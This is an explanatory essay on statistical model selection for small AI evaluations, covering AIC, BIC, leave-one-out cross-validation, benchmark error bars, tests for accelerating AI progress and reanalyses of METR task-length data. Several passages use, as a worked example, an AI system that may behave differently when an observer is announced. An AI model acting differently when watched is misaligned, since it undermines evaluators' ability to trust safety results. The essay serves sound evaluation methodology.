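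The implied levels are accurate only if the chi-square approximation is. Koen simulated brightness measurements of a star through 19 filters and tested whether each criterion would add a parameter for dust between the star and the telescope. When there was no dust, AIC added the parameter in 11% to 13% of samples and BIC in 7% to 8%, depending on the measurement noise. Koen considers both criteria too liberal. In his other simulation, the criteria chose between one group and two from 1,000 observations. AIC found a nonexistent second group about 12% of the time, twice the 6% that the chi-square distribution implies for six extra parameters. BIC never did, but its threshold was above 41, and Koen calls its performance "dismal" when the data came from two overlapping groups. A test whose threshold was set by simulation detected the second group more than 99% of the time.

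### A straight line or a line with a break

Small samples matter most when each observation is an AI system. Suppose an analyst plots a measure of capability against release date and compares a straight line with a line whose slope changes once. The straight line has three parameters (an intercept, a slope and the error variance). The second line has five, because it adds a second slope and the date of the change.

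With 12 systems, AIC selects the line with a break if the break raises $W$ by more than 4, and BIC does so if the break raises $W$ by more than $2\ln 12$, or about 5. AICc adds a term to AIC that is $24/8 = 3$ for the straight line and $60/6 = 10$ for the line with a break, so its threshold is $4 + (10 - 3) = 11$. With eight systems, the terms are 6 and 30, and the threshold is 28. With six systems, AICc is undefined for the line with a break.

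These thresholds are easier to judge as reductions in scatter. In a regression with normal errors,

$$W = n \ln\frac{s^2_{\text{line}}}{s^2_{\text{break}}}$$

where $s^2$ is the residual variance, the average squared distance of the points from the fitted line. The break must therefore reduce the residual variance by a fraction of at least $1 - e^{-W/n}$.

We can also calculate exact false-alarm rates for a simpler comparison with the same number of parameters, in which the analyst adds two ordinary terms to the line, such as the square and cube of the date. If the true trend is straight, the chance that $W$ exceeds a threshold $c$ is $e^{-c(n-4)/2n}$.

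| | Threshold for $W$ | Required fall in residual variance | False alarms with two ordinary terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, 12 systems | 4 | 28% | 26% |
| BIC, 12 systems | 5 | 34% | 19% |
| AICc, 12 systems | 11 | 60% | 3% |
| AIC, 8 systems | 4 | 39% | 37% |
| BIC, 8 systems | 4.2 | 41% | 35% |
| AICc, 8 systems | 28 | 97% | 0.1% |

AIC and BIC both overfit badly here. The large-sample formula gives AIC a false-alarm rate of 14% for two extra parameters, but with eight systems the actual rate is 37%. AICc fixes this but loses almost all power. With eight systems, it selects the broken line only if the break shrinks the typical distance between the points and the line to about a sixth of what it was. This requires a dramatic change of slope and points very close to the broken line. Otherwise AICc selects the steady trend, and that selection is almost no evidence about whether progress has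 accelerated.

The date of the break isn't an ordinary parameter, although all of these figures treat it as one. If the trend is straight, the two slopes are equal and moving the break doesn't change the likelihood. Wilks's theorem then fails, as it does for mixtures, and so do the usual derivations of AIC, AICc and BIC. Searching for the best date also makes it more likely that scatter alone will produce an apparent break, and it isn't clear that a penalty for one parameter is the right size to offset this. As with mixtures, the analyst can find a proper threshold by simulating straight trends with the same release dates and scatter.

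Fixing the break date in advance avoids the search and removes a parameter, which lowers AICc's threshold from 11 to 4.7 with 12 systems and from 28 to 9.3 with eight. This is legitimate only if the date comes from outside the data, for example from a known change in how developers train their systems, because choosing the date by looking at where the plotted points seem to turn is still a search.

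### When an extra parameter improves prediction

AIC is designed to select the model that predicts best, which is why its threshold is 2 per parameter. Keeping the value that the simpler model assumes adds a squared error equal to the noncentrality $\lambda$, in units of the squared standard error. Estimating the parameter instead gives a squared error that averages 1. The extra parameter therefore improves prediction, on average, only if $\lambda$ is greater than about 1. The average value of $W$ is $1+\lambda$, so it exceeds AIC's threshold of 2 when $\lambda$ is greater than 1.

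This also explains the earlier break-even gap of 12 or 13 percentage points, which is one standard error with 20 runs per condition and rates around 20%. For rates of 10% and 30%, $\lambda$ reaches 1 at about eight runs per condition, but $W$ doesn't typically reach 3.84 until about 30. Between those sample sizes, the two-rate model gives better predictions on average, but in most samples the 5% test does not select it.

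AIC gets this right only on average. With 10 runs per condition, $\lambda$ is 1.3, so the model with two rates predicts better than the model with one, but AIC still chooses the single-rate model in about 60% of samples.

BIC's threshold grows with the logarithm of the sample size, while $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the sample size. With enough data, BIC will therefore almost never add a useless parameter or miss a real one, a property statisticians call consistency. AIC is not consistent, because its false-alarm rate stays at 16% even with a million runs. AIC is instead efficient, meaning that its prediction error approaches that of the best candidate when reality is more complicated than every model on the list. *Using Akaike's information theoretic criterion in mixed-effects modeling of pharmacokinetic data* prefers AIC for this reason, since nobody expects to find the correct model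 of how a drug moves through a body. It also cites a result by Yang that no single criterion may be able to be both consistent and efficient.

Consistency offers little assurance in a small evaluation because it describes what happens as the data grow without limit. With 20 runs per condition, BIC chooses the single-rate model about 60% of the time when that model is false.

### What counts as an observation, and what counts as a parameter

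BIC's penalty depends on $n$, which is ambiguous when an evaluation runs each task several times. BIC favors adding one parameter only if doing so raises twice the log-likelihood by more than $\ln n$. For METR's data, that threshold is 4.4 if $n$ counts the 79 task families, 5.4 if it counts the 228 tasks and 7.5 if it counts the 1,800 runs. These thresholds correspond to tests at roughly the 4%, 2% and 0.6% levels, so the choice of $n$ could reverse the conclusion drawn from the same fit.

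Researchers in other fields have counted the sample size differently. *Using Bonferroni, BIC and AIC to assess evidence for alternative biological pathways* analyses fertility treatments in which each cycle may involve several embryos. It uses the number of cycles, because doctors observed the outcome only for the patient, not for each embryo. *Modality independent or modality specific*, a study of how confident people are in what they see and hear, counts every trial of every participant. The more defensible count depends on what the parameter describes. If it describes how tasks differ from one another, the number of tasks is the better choice.

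When repeated runs are correlated, the analyst has to include the correlation in the model itself, because changing $n$ doesn't correct a likelihood that treats the runs as independent. In the earlier example of 20 scenarios per condition with five correlated runs each, the 5% test had a false-alarm rate of 33%. AIC's rate would be 48%. BIC's would be 25% with $n$ set to the 200 runs and 34% with $n$ set to the 40 scenarios, since the smaller count lowers the threshold.

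When two models have the same number of parameters, such as two S-shaped curves that each have a midpoint and a slope, AIC, AICc and BIC penalize them equally. All three then select whichever model fits better, however small the margin. The scores do not correct for one curve being able to take more shapes than the other. *Assessing the practical differences between model selection methods in inferences about choice* makes this criticism of counting parameters in psychology, where models with the same number of parameters can differ widely in the data they can fit.

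Scores are also comparable only when the models describe the same data. *RobustiPy*, a software package for running many versions of an analysis, restricts comparisons to models with the same outcome variable, type of likelihood and sample. An analyst can break this rule without noticing by comparing a line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon with a curve fitted to the horizon in minutes. The difference between their AIC values partly reflects the change of scale.

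### Scoring each observation by leaving it out

Cross-validation measures prediction more directly. The analyst leaves out part of the data, fits the model to the rest, scores its prediction for the missing part, and repeats the process until every observation has had a turn. In the Bayesian leave-one-out version, the score is

$$\text{ELPD-LOO} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

where $p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$ is the probability that the model assigns to observation $i$ after learning from all the others. Higher is better. ELPD stands for expected log predictive density, the quantity that the sum estimates.

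Leave-one-out cross-validation can be worked by hand for the 40-run example. We assume that before the data every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, and we leave out one clean run with an announced observer. The two-rate model is fitted to the other 19 runs in that condition, of which 17 were clean, and gives the missing run a probability of $18/21$, or 86%, of being clean. The one-rate model is fitted to all 39 other runs, of which 31 were clean, and gives a probability of $32/41$, or 78%. The two-rate model's log score on this run is therefore higher by $\ln(0.857/0.780) = 0.09$. Its score is higher on some runs and lower on others, and its total over all 40 is higher by 0.33. Half the difference in AIC is 0.30, which is close because leave-one-out cross-validation and AIC agree in large samples under standard conditions.

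Refitting a complicated model for every observation would take too long. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) describes a method that fits the model once and reweights the result to approximate leaving out each observation. WAIC, which Sumio Watanabe introduced in 2010, also needs only one fit. For each observation, it takes the log of the model's average predictive probability and subtracts a penalty equal to the variance of the log-likelihood across plausible parameter values. The penalties add up to an effective number of parameters, which is useful when the model pulls related estimates toward a common average, so each parameter is only partly free. WAIC agrees with leave-one-out in large samples. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, which compared such methods for evolutionary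 trees, recommends leave-one-out as the main method and WAIC as a complement for large datasets.

#### The standard error of a small difference

ELPD-LOO is a sum over observations, so an analyst can estimate the standard error of the difference between two models from how much that difference varies across observations. In the 40-run example, the difference is 0.33 and its standard error is 1.57, nearly five times as large, so the comparison doesn't show which model predicts better.

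This standard error is itself unreliable in small samples. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, compared nested regressions whose true predictive performance they could calculate, using 2,000 simulated datasets for each of many settings, with 16 to 1,024 observations per dataset. The usual standard error was mostly too small when there were few observations or the models made similar predictions. One reason is that the individual scores are not independent, since each observation helps to fit the model that predicts the others.

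More data does not always solve the problem. Suppose the extra effect is zero and chance puts its estimate $Z$ standard errors away from zero. In a large sample, the richer model will then predict a new dataset of the same size worse than the simpler model by $Z^2/2$, but its leave-one-out score will be better by $Z^2/2 - 1$. If $Z$ is 2, the richer model appears to be ahead by 1 when it is really behind by 2. Leave-one-out therefore favours the richer model most in the samples where that model predicts worst. Sivula and colleagues found this negative correlation between the estimated and true differences in their simulations. They also proved, for a linear regression, that the error in the estimated difference stays strongly skewed however large the sample becomes, so a normal approximation never describes it well. They point out that this does little practical harm if the goal is prediction,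 because the two models then predict almost equally well. It is more serious for an evaluator who wants to know whether the effect exists.

The leave-one-out software that accompanies Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, now warns about these cases. According to Stan's *loo glossary*, it flags any comparison with fewer than 100 observations or a difference below 4, and for small samples it suggests doubling the standard error as a rough correction. The same problems affect the probability it reports that the lower-scoring model really predicts worse. In the forum thread *New loo package CRAN release v.2.10.0*, a user reported a probability of 1 for two models with essentially identical predictions.

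Vehtari and Bockting (2025), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, predict the energy content of milk in 17 primate species from brain composition and body mass. The model with both predictors has a cross-validation score 3.1 to 3.7 higher than the three simpler models, and the software calculates a probability of at least 95% that each simpler model predicts worse. Doubling the standard errors lowers these probabilities to between 80% and 92%, and Vehtari and Bockting conclude that the models do not differ practically or statistically in predictive performance. Yet in the model with both predictors, the 95% intervals for both effects exclude zero.

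Showing that a parameter improves prediction usually takes more data than showing that it isn't zero. *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for experimental psychology* accepts a model as better only if its lead in predictive accuracy is above 4 and more than twice the standard error. Suppose the true rates are 10% and 30%, and the sample matches them exactly. With 100 runs per condition, the two-rate model leads by about 5.5, which fails the rule because it is less than twice the standard error of about 3.5. The likelihood ratio test on the same data gives a p-value of 0.0003. If the sample matches the true rates, the two-rate model passes AIC from about 16 runs per condition, the 5% test from about 30 and BIC from about 33, but it passes this rule only from about 145. "No meaningful difference in predictive accuracy" is therefore a very weak reason to report that observation has no effect.

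Repeated runs raise the same issue for cross-validation as for BIC. Leaving out one run while keeping the task's other runs measures prediction of further runs on familiar tasks, so an analyst who wants to measure prediction on new tasks has to leave out whole tasks. Sivula and colleagues expect that, when each score covers a whole group, the reliability of the standard error depends on the number of groups. An evaluation with 30 tasks and ten runs of each would then have 30 observations for this purpose, well under the software's limit of 100.

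### The dispute over leave-one-out selection

The opposite complaint about leave-one-out is that it never gives a true simple model strong support. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, consider general laws such as "all ravens are black" and ask how support for the law grows as an observer sees more black ravens and no others. The same mathematics applies to an AI system that has never misbehaved. One model sets the rate of misbehaviour to exactly zero, and the other treats every rate as equally plausible beforehand. After $n$ clean runs, the zero-rate model leads on ELPD-LOO by

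$$n\ln\frac{n+1}{n}$$

The zero-rate model's score is 0.95 higher than the other model's after 10 clean runs, and the difference never exceeds 1 however many clean runs there are. If each score is exponentiated and divided by the sum of the exponentials to give a weight, the zero-rate model's weight is 0.72 after 10 clean runs and never exceeds 0.731. But the Bayes factor in its favour grows from 11 after 10 clean runs to 1,001 after 1,000.

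The zero-rate model's lead stays bounded because the flexible model is fitted to the clean runs. As $n$ grows, the flexible model's prediction for each run approaches certainty, and its loss per run shrinks as fast as the number of runs increases. With another common prior, which puts more plausibility on rates near 0 and 1, each additional clean run lowers the weight of the zero-rate model, from 0.67 after the first toward a limit of 0.62. Gronau and Wagenmakers conclude that leave-one-out unduly favours complex models. They find the same limit of 0.731 when the simple model is a fair coin and the data contain equal numbers of heads and tails.

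Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, reply that nobody should use leave-one-out cross-validation this way. They recommend reporting the uncertainty of the difference between the models' scores. If that leaves no clear winner, they would average the models or build a larger one that includes both, rather than select either. They also object to the assumption that one of the candidates is exactly true, which they think almost never holds. If a coin is fair, the richer model will give an estimate very close to one half, and they see little practical difference between reporting that estimate and reporting that the coin is fair. For prediction they usually prefer the richer of two nested models, after checking it carefully and giving it sensible priors, because it is less likely to understate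 uncertainty.

In their *Rejoinder* (2019), Gronau and Wagenmakers answer that scientists in their field, mathematical psychology, want to know which theory the data support, and that prediction is only a means to that end. They also argue that every model is a simplification, so if we couldn't assign probabilities to models because none of the candidates is true, we also couldn't assign them to parameter values within a model.

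The disagreement is largely about purpose. A leave-one-out weight is a poor way to tell whether a system behaves differently under observation, whichever model it favors. But Vehtari and colleagues' preference for the richer model suits an evaluator asking that question well, because the two-rate model estimates the difference and gives an interval around it, while the one-rate model assumes there is no difference.

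In their reply, Vehtari and colleagues also point out that leave-one-out cross-validation uses the observed data as a stand-in for future data, a limitation that matters more for safety than the bounded weight does. If a system misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain no lapses, and every leave-one-out score will be the same as if the true rate were zero. They suggest moving the true rate gradually away from zero and recording how large it must be before the method favours the richer model. With 100 runs, the zero-rate model stays ahead until the first lapse appears in the sample, and even a system that misbehaves on average once in 100 runs has a 37% chance of showing no lapses.

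## Simulations in which the true model is known

With real results, nobody can check whether the chosen model was the right one. In a simulation, the analyst chooses the true model, generates artificial data from it, applies a selection rule, and repeats this thousands of times. Counting the wrong choices gives the rule's error rates without relying on large-sample formulas. The 40-run example was small enough to work through all 441 possible pairs of counts, but most models have far too many possible results for that.

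Dziak, Coffman and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity and specificity of information criteria*, describe underfitting and overfitting in the language of medical testing. A rule's sensitivity is its power, and its specificity is how often it keeps the simpler model when that model is true. A simulation has to report both rates, because a rule that always picks the richer model has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity. Dziak and colleagues also remark that some fields use AIC or BIC out of habit, without a clear reason.

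### Searching for breaks and groups

People usually get faster at a task with practice, along a curve that flattens over time. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* asks whether a person's curve is one smooth piece or several, which is much like asking whether AI progress has changed pace. To choose a selection method, the study simulated curves of both kinds and counted the errors:

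| | Finds a break in a one-piece curve | Misses a break in a several-piece curve |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 52% | 5% |
| AICc | 48% | 6% |
| BIC | 0% | 48% |
| A modified AICc | 18% | 22% |

BIC was the least accurate criterion overall in the study because it missed so many real breaks. AIC's false-alarm rate was far above its usual 16%, and AICc's was only slightly lower, probably because neither criterion accounts for the search over possible break points.

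BIC is similarly insensitive when the number of units is small. *Latent class bivariate model for the meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy studies* simulated collections of medical studies and used AIC and BIC to judge whether each collection contained one group of studies or two groups in which the medical test had different accuracy. Unless the groups differed enormously, BIC needed more than 25 studies to detect the second group, while AIC needed fewer. When there was only one group, BIC almost never selected two, but AIC reliably avoided this error only with up to about 25 studies.

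An evaluator with a dozen AI systems might similarly ask whether some react to being watched and others don't. If BIC selects a model with a single group, that is very weak evidence that the systems are alike.

### More candidates, more ways to be wrong

Analysts often compare more than two models. Suppose the simplest model is true and each of five rivals adds one useless parameter, unrelated to the others. AIC favors the true model over any one rival about 84% of the time, but over all five only about 42% of the time. With 40 observations, BIC favors the true model over all five about 75% of the time.

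In 2025 Piray proposed a way to calculate the power of such comparisons in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers fit several models of a mental process to each participant's behaviour. According to *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection*, the framework focuses on random-effects Bayesian model selection, which lets participants follow different models and estimates how common each model is. Piray found that power falls as candidate models are added, and suggested that many published studies had too little power.

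That reply questions the assumptions behind Piray's calculation, and a second reply, *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies*, focuses on the assumed effect size. It credits Piray with a new way to control false positives but notes that the field has little agreement on how to do power analysis for these models. The dispute is hard to avoid because researchers have to guess the effect size, which here is how much the candidate models' predictions differ, before seeing the data. The practical lesson for evaluators is to drop candidates that wouldn't change any decision.

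### When the simpler model has more power

So far the simpler model has missed things, but an analyst can also gain power by simplifying if the part left out isn't under investigation.

Barr and colleagues (2013) advised psychologists to use the richest model their experiment's design allows. If an experiment measures the same people and the same test items under two conditions, this model lets the effect of the condition vary from person to person and from item to item. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues simulated such an experiment in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) to measure the drawbacks of this advice. Fifty people responded to 20 items under both conditions, giving 2,000 response times. In some simulations, the condition slowed responses by 25 milliseconds on average, and in others it had no average effect. Individual responses varied around their expected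 values with a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds.

In the first simulations, the effect was identical for every person and item, so the extra parts of the richest model were useless. Over 10,000 simulated datasets, the richest model detected the 25-millisecond effect 36% of the time, and the simplest model, which assumes a constant effect, detected it 46% of the time. When there was no average effect, the false-alarm rate was 3.0% for the richest model and 5.1% for the simplest. The richest model was therefore stricter than the intended 5% test, which reduced its power.

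In the second simulation, the effect did vary across people and items, so the richest model was the true one. Matuschek and colleagues compared it with a model chosen from the data by starting with the richest model and removing one feature at a time until a likelihood ratio test showed a significant loss of fit. When the effect's standard deviation across people and items was below about 40 milliseconds, the chosen model had more power than the true one, and its false-alarm rate was not much higher than the true model's maximum. In a smaller experiment, with 30 people and 10 items, the advantage was relatively larger and lasted up to a standard deviation of about 90 milliseconds.

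The significance level for removing a feature was 20%. A 5% test would have required strong evidence to keep each feature, and with this little data it would have removed many that mattered.

Always using the simplest model would be a mistake, though. By the usual variance formulas, its false-alarm rate in the larger experiment is about 12% if the effect's standard deviation is 40 milliseconds and about 43% if it is 120 milliseconds. The second rate is so high because the model estimates the standard error of the average effect as 14 milliseconds, when it is actually about 34.

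In a safety evaluation, the AI systems take the place of the people and the scenarios that of the items. Simplifying the rest of the model in this way may help an evaluator who wants to know whether an announced observer changes behaviour on average, but it would not help one who wants to know whether the observer matters more in some scenarios than in others, because the simplification removes that variation from the model.

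### Error bars on small benchmarks

Evaluators who never compare models explicitly still choose between them when they use error bars. If a 95% interval for the difference between two rates excludes zero, the evaluator reports two rates rather than one. An interval that is too narrow will exclude zero too often, which wrongly favors the more complex two-rate model.

The usual error bar for a success rate $\hat p$ on $N$ questions is

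$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how many results are enough. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The usual interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

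The failures are much larger than that average when a behaviour is rare. If an AI system misbehaves in 1% of runs and the evaluator does 100 runs, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. In the 37% of samples with no misbehaviour, $\hat p$ is zero, so the interval is a single point at zero.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of from the estimate. It includes every rate $p$ that satisfies

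$$|\hat p-p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If a system never misbehaves in 20 runs, the Wilson interval for its rate of misbehavior is 0 to 16%. For the system that misbehaves 1% of the time, the Wilson interval computed from 100 runs contains the true rate in about 92% of samples.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand. The Bayesian interval had an advantage in the main simulation because the true rates came from the uniform distribution it assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. The Wilson interval makes no such assumption, so its good performance there is more impressive. Bowyer and colleagues also repeated the test with other distributions.

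They also simulated groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. On small benchmarks, the usual interval was too narrow even after the standard correction for groups. They prefer a Bayesian model here, partly because it can represent the groups directly and few good alternatives exist.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* also used simulations to choose methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and built those methods into a free program, evalstats. The paper warns against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results. Bowyer and colleagues also found these intervals too narrow. For example, if a system has no lapses in 20 runs, every resample has no lapses either, so the interval again has zero width.

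The program is designed to produce intervals slightly wider than necessary and reports no statistics below 15 items. According to the paper, controlling false positives without losing power is hardest around that size. The cutoff is partly a matter of scope, and an evaluator with ten runs can still calculate an exact interval.

Simulations also revealed an error that intervals for sampling noise can't correct. Evaluators often use one AI system to grade another's answers, and justify this by showing that the grader agrees closely with people on a sample. The evalstats paper finds that tests on the raw grades produce too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement on numerical grades, the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". A grader can agree with people on most answers and still slightly favour long ones. If one system writes longer answers, the test may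 then show a difference in quality that doesn't exist, and a larger sample makes this mistake more likely. The program corrects for the grader's bias by estimating it from a smaller set of at least 15 human grades.

### A test for accelerating AI progress

The simulation closest to a real question in AI safety concerns how soon an analyst could notice that AI progress had sped up. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put AI systems on a common scale. Because new systems soon saturate any single benchmark, they combined 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks with a logistic curve like METR's:

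$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where $C$ is the system's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ determines how sharply scores rise with capability. On this scale, the best systems improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

To test whether the scale could reveal an acceleration, they simulated data in which capability rose along a straight line until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and then two, four or eight times as fast. Benchmarks became harder at a constant pace. A typical setup had 30 benchmarks and 600 systems over ten years, and each system had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Using only these scores, they estimated each system's capability, fitted a line with one break to the frontier systems, and chose the break date that fitted best. They counted the result as an acceleration if the ratio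 of the slope after the break to the slope before it exceeded a threshold.

When all systems accelerated and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection speed. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every system accelerated than when only a quarter did.

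Ho and colleagues then simulated progress with no acceleration. The analysis falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just accelerated, and the method never misses a real acceleration. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm should raise the analyst's estimate only to about 23%.

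The rule is loose because it uses only the ratio of the slopes, without accounting for their uncertainty. As a rough illustration, suppose the old slope is known to be 0.55 units a year and five frontier systems appear at equal intervals over the next three months. If each system's capability scatters around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, the new slope has a standard error of about 0.25, and chance alone will make it at least twice the old slope only 1.5% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.2 units, this will happen 29% of the time. The false-alarm rate for a threshold of 2 therefore depends on the scatter, and choosing the best break date raises it further.

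With eight systems, AICc would miss almost any real acceleration, while the ratio rule accepts a break on very little evidence. Both problems come from having few frontier systems after the break, so whether an analyst underfits or overfits depends heavily on which rule they use.

Ho and colleagues were surprised that the size of the acceleration hardly affected how quickly they detected it. Noise could help explain this. If it often pushes the ratio over the threshold, the detection times for twofold and fourfold accelerations would differ less. A threshold of 2 is also an odd choice for detecting a doubling. As data accumulate, the estimated ratio should settle near 2, so at any single check it would exceed the threshold only about half the time.

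Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and suggest using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. They propose borrowing from sequential testing, which sets thresholds for repeated checks as new data arrive. That would be an improvement, because each new AI system gives a monitor another chance to raise a false alarm.

In the real scores, the method found the best break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it. This 1.95-fold acceleration was just under the threshold of 2, so it did not count as a detection. But a ratio of 2.01 would hardly have been stronger evidence, and with false alarms this common, neither ratio would establish that progress had accelerated. Reporting an interval for the ratio would be more useful than reporting only whether it passed the threshold.

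Ho and colleagues point out that METR's time horizons also suggested an acceleration in 2024, when the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four. This agreement is encouraging, but the two analyses cover many of the same AI systems, so they are not fully independent.

### When none of the candidates is true

All of these error rates depend on how the data were simulated. In the acceleration test, progress followed either a straight line or a line with one sudden break, and the noise was normally distributed. When Ho and colleagues checked the noise in the real data, three of four statistical tests detected a departure from a normal distribution. A single number also cannot fully describe a system's capability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than its overall score predicted, and several Claude systems did worse than predicted on one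 that involves images. If developers began to concentrate on skills that many benchmarks measure, the common scale could show an acceleration that did not extend to other skills. The simulation does not estimate how often that would happen.

The simulation also doesn't show how the rule behaves when progress speeds up gradually. If the pace of improvement rose steadily from 0.18 to 0.86 units a year over the whole period, with systems spread evenly through it, a line with a break in the middle would have slopes of about 0.35 and 0.69. Those are almost exactly the slopes Ho and colleagues found, but in this case there would be no break, and both of their candidate models would be false.

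*Model selection and psychological theory* (2012) compares AIC and BIC in simulations and concludes that the choice between them depends partly on whether it makes sense to speak of a true model. The guarantee that BIC will select the true model, given enough data, assumes that the true model is among the candidates. According to the paper, the choice also depends on the research question, the study design and how serious each kind of error would be.

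An analyst can still simulate a world in which every candidate model is false, but then has to measure how far each model's predictions are from the truth instead of how often the rule picks the true model. If the pace of improvement had risen steadily over three years, as in the example, and kept rising, capability would increase by about 1.0 unit in the following year. The straight line predicts an increase of about 0.5, and the line with a break predicts about 0.7. Both predictions are too low, but the line with a break would be more useful to an evaluator preparing for next year's systems because its prediction is closer.

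## Reanalyses of how success falls with task length

METR's logistic curve shows how success falls as tasks get longer, but not why. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers fitted other curves to METR's public results to test whether an AI agent (a system that works through a task step by step on its own) becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. If most failures come early, a supervisor should watch the start of a task closely, but if errors accumulate, late checks are more useful.

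### One half-life per system

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with length measured by the time a human would need. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The whole decline can be described by a single number, the agent's half-life, which equals METR's 50% time horizon.

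Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and an agent that fails any of them fails the whole task. This would mean that agents rarely recover from their mistakes. His model predicts that the 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

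He drew the new curves over METR's for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others. Because his curve has one parameter and METR's has two, he argued that a constant failure rate should be the default until someone found a systematic departure from it. He recommended testing for such a departure but did not do so himself.

Simplicity alone doesn't favour a constant failure rate, though. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, assumes that an agent fails when the hardest subtask is too hard for it. Suppose $n_A$ random numbers are drawn for the agent and $n_T$ for the task, all from the same distribution, and the agent succeeds if the highest number is its own. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability of success is $n_A/(n_A+n_T)$. If $n_T$ is proportional to human time, this is METR's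 curve with the slope fixed at 1, so it has one free parameter, as a constant failure rate does. The slopes that METR's code estimated for 14 AI systems ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Ord replied that he saw the constant failure rate as a null hypothesis and expected something to beat it eventually.

### A failure rate that can change

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, calls the failure rate a hazard. Its usual next step after a constant hazard is the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter $\kappa$. If $S(t)$ is the probability of success on a task of human length $t$, the three curves in the dispute are

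$$\text{exponential: } S(t)=e^{-t/s}$$

$$\text{Weibull: } S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^\kappa}$$

$$\text{log-logistic: } S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}$$

The log-logistic curve is METR's logistic curve written in terms of time instead of its logarithm. Ord's exponential curve is nested in the Weibull as the case $\kappa = 1$. The Weibull failure rate is proportional to $t^{\kappa-1}$, so it falls with task length if $\kappa$ is below 1 and rises if $\kappa$ is above 1.

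Hamilton (2026) fitted the Weibull and log-logistic curves to METR's data. The estimated shape parameter was below 1 for every AI system, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For the human professionals who attempted the same tasks, it was about 0.37. Newer systems had much lower failure rates overall, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human value. Hamilton suggested that people who get through the first few minutes of a task seldom fail later, while AI systems keep making random errors throughout. He warned that he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data.

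These results changed Ord's mind because the Weibull's shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every system. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) acknowledged that the Weibull's better fit alone would not have been decisive, since the exponential is nested in it.

METR's data were sufficient to reject much earlier the exponential model, which assumes a constant failure rate. Suppose the true curve is a Weibull with a shape of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of one hour, and an evaluator runs unrelated tasks once each, with lengths spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 16 hours. By the expected-counts method, a likelihood ratio test needs only about 80 tasks to reject a constant failure rate with 80% power. With 170 tasks, as in METR's original suite, the power is about 98%. Overlap between tasks reduces the power, but the constant rate went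 unrejected for nine months mainly because nobody had published a formal test.

#### Fourteen systems, one set of tasks

If the estimates for 14 systems were independent and equally likely to fall on either side of 1, all 14 would fall below it about once in 16,000 tries. But the systems attempted largely the same tasks, so any peculiarity of those tasks affects every estimate. Nguyen and Fithian found, for example, that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI systems than tasks taking 30 minutes. A flat stretch like this makes the fitted curve shallower for many systems, which lowers the estimated shape.

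A few failures on easy tasks can have the same effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the effect of changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This made the logistic curve much steeper, so the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. If some short tasks are faulty, they could flatten every system's curve.

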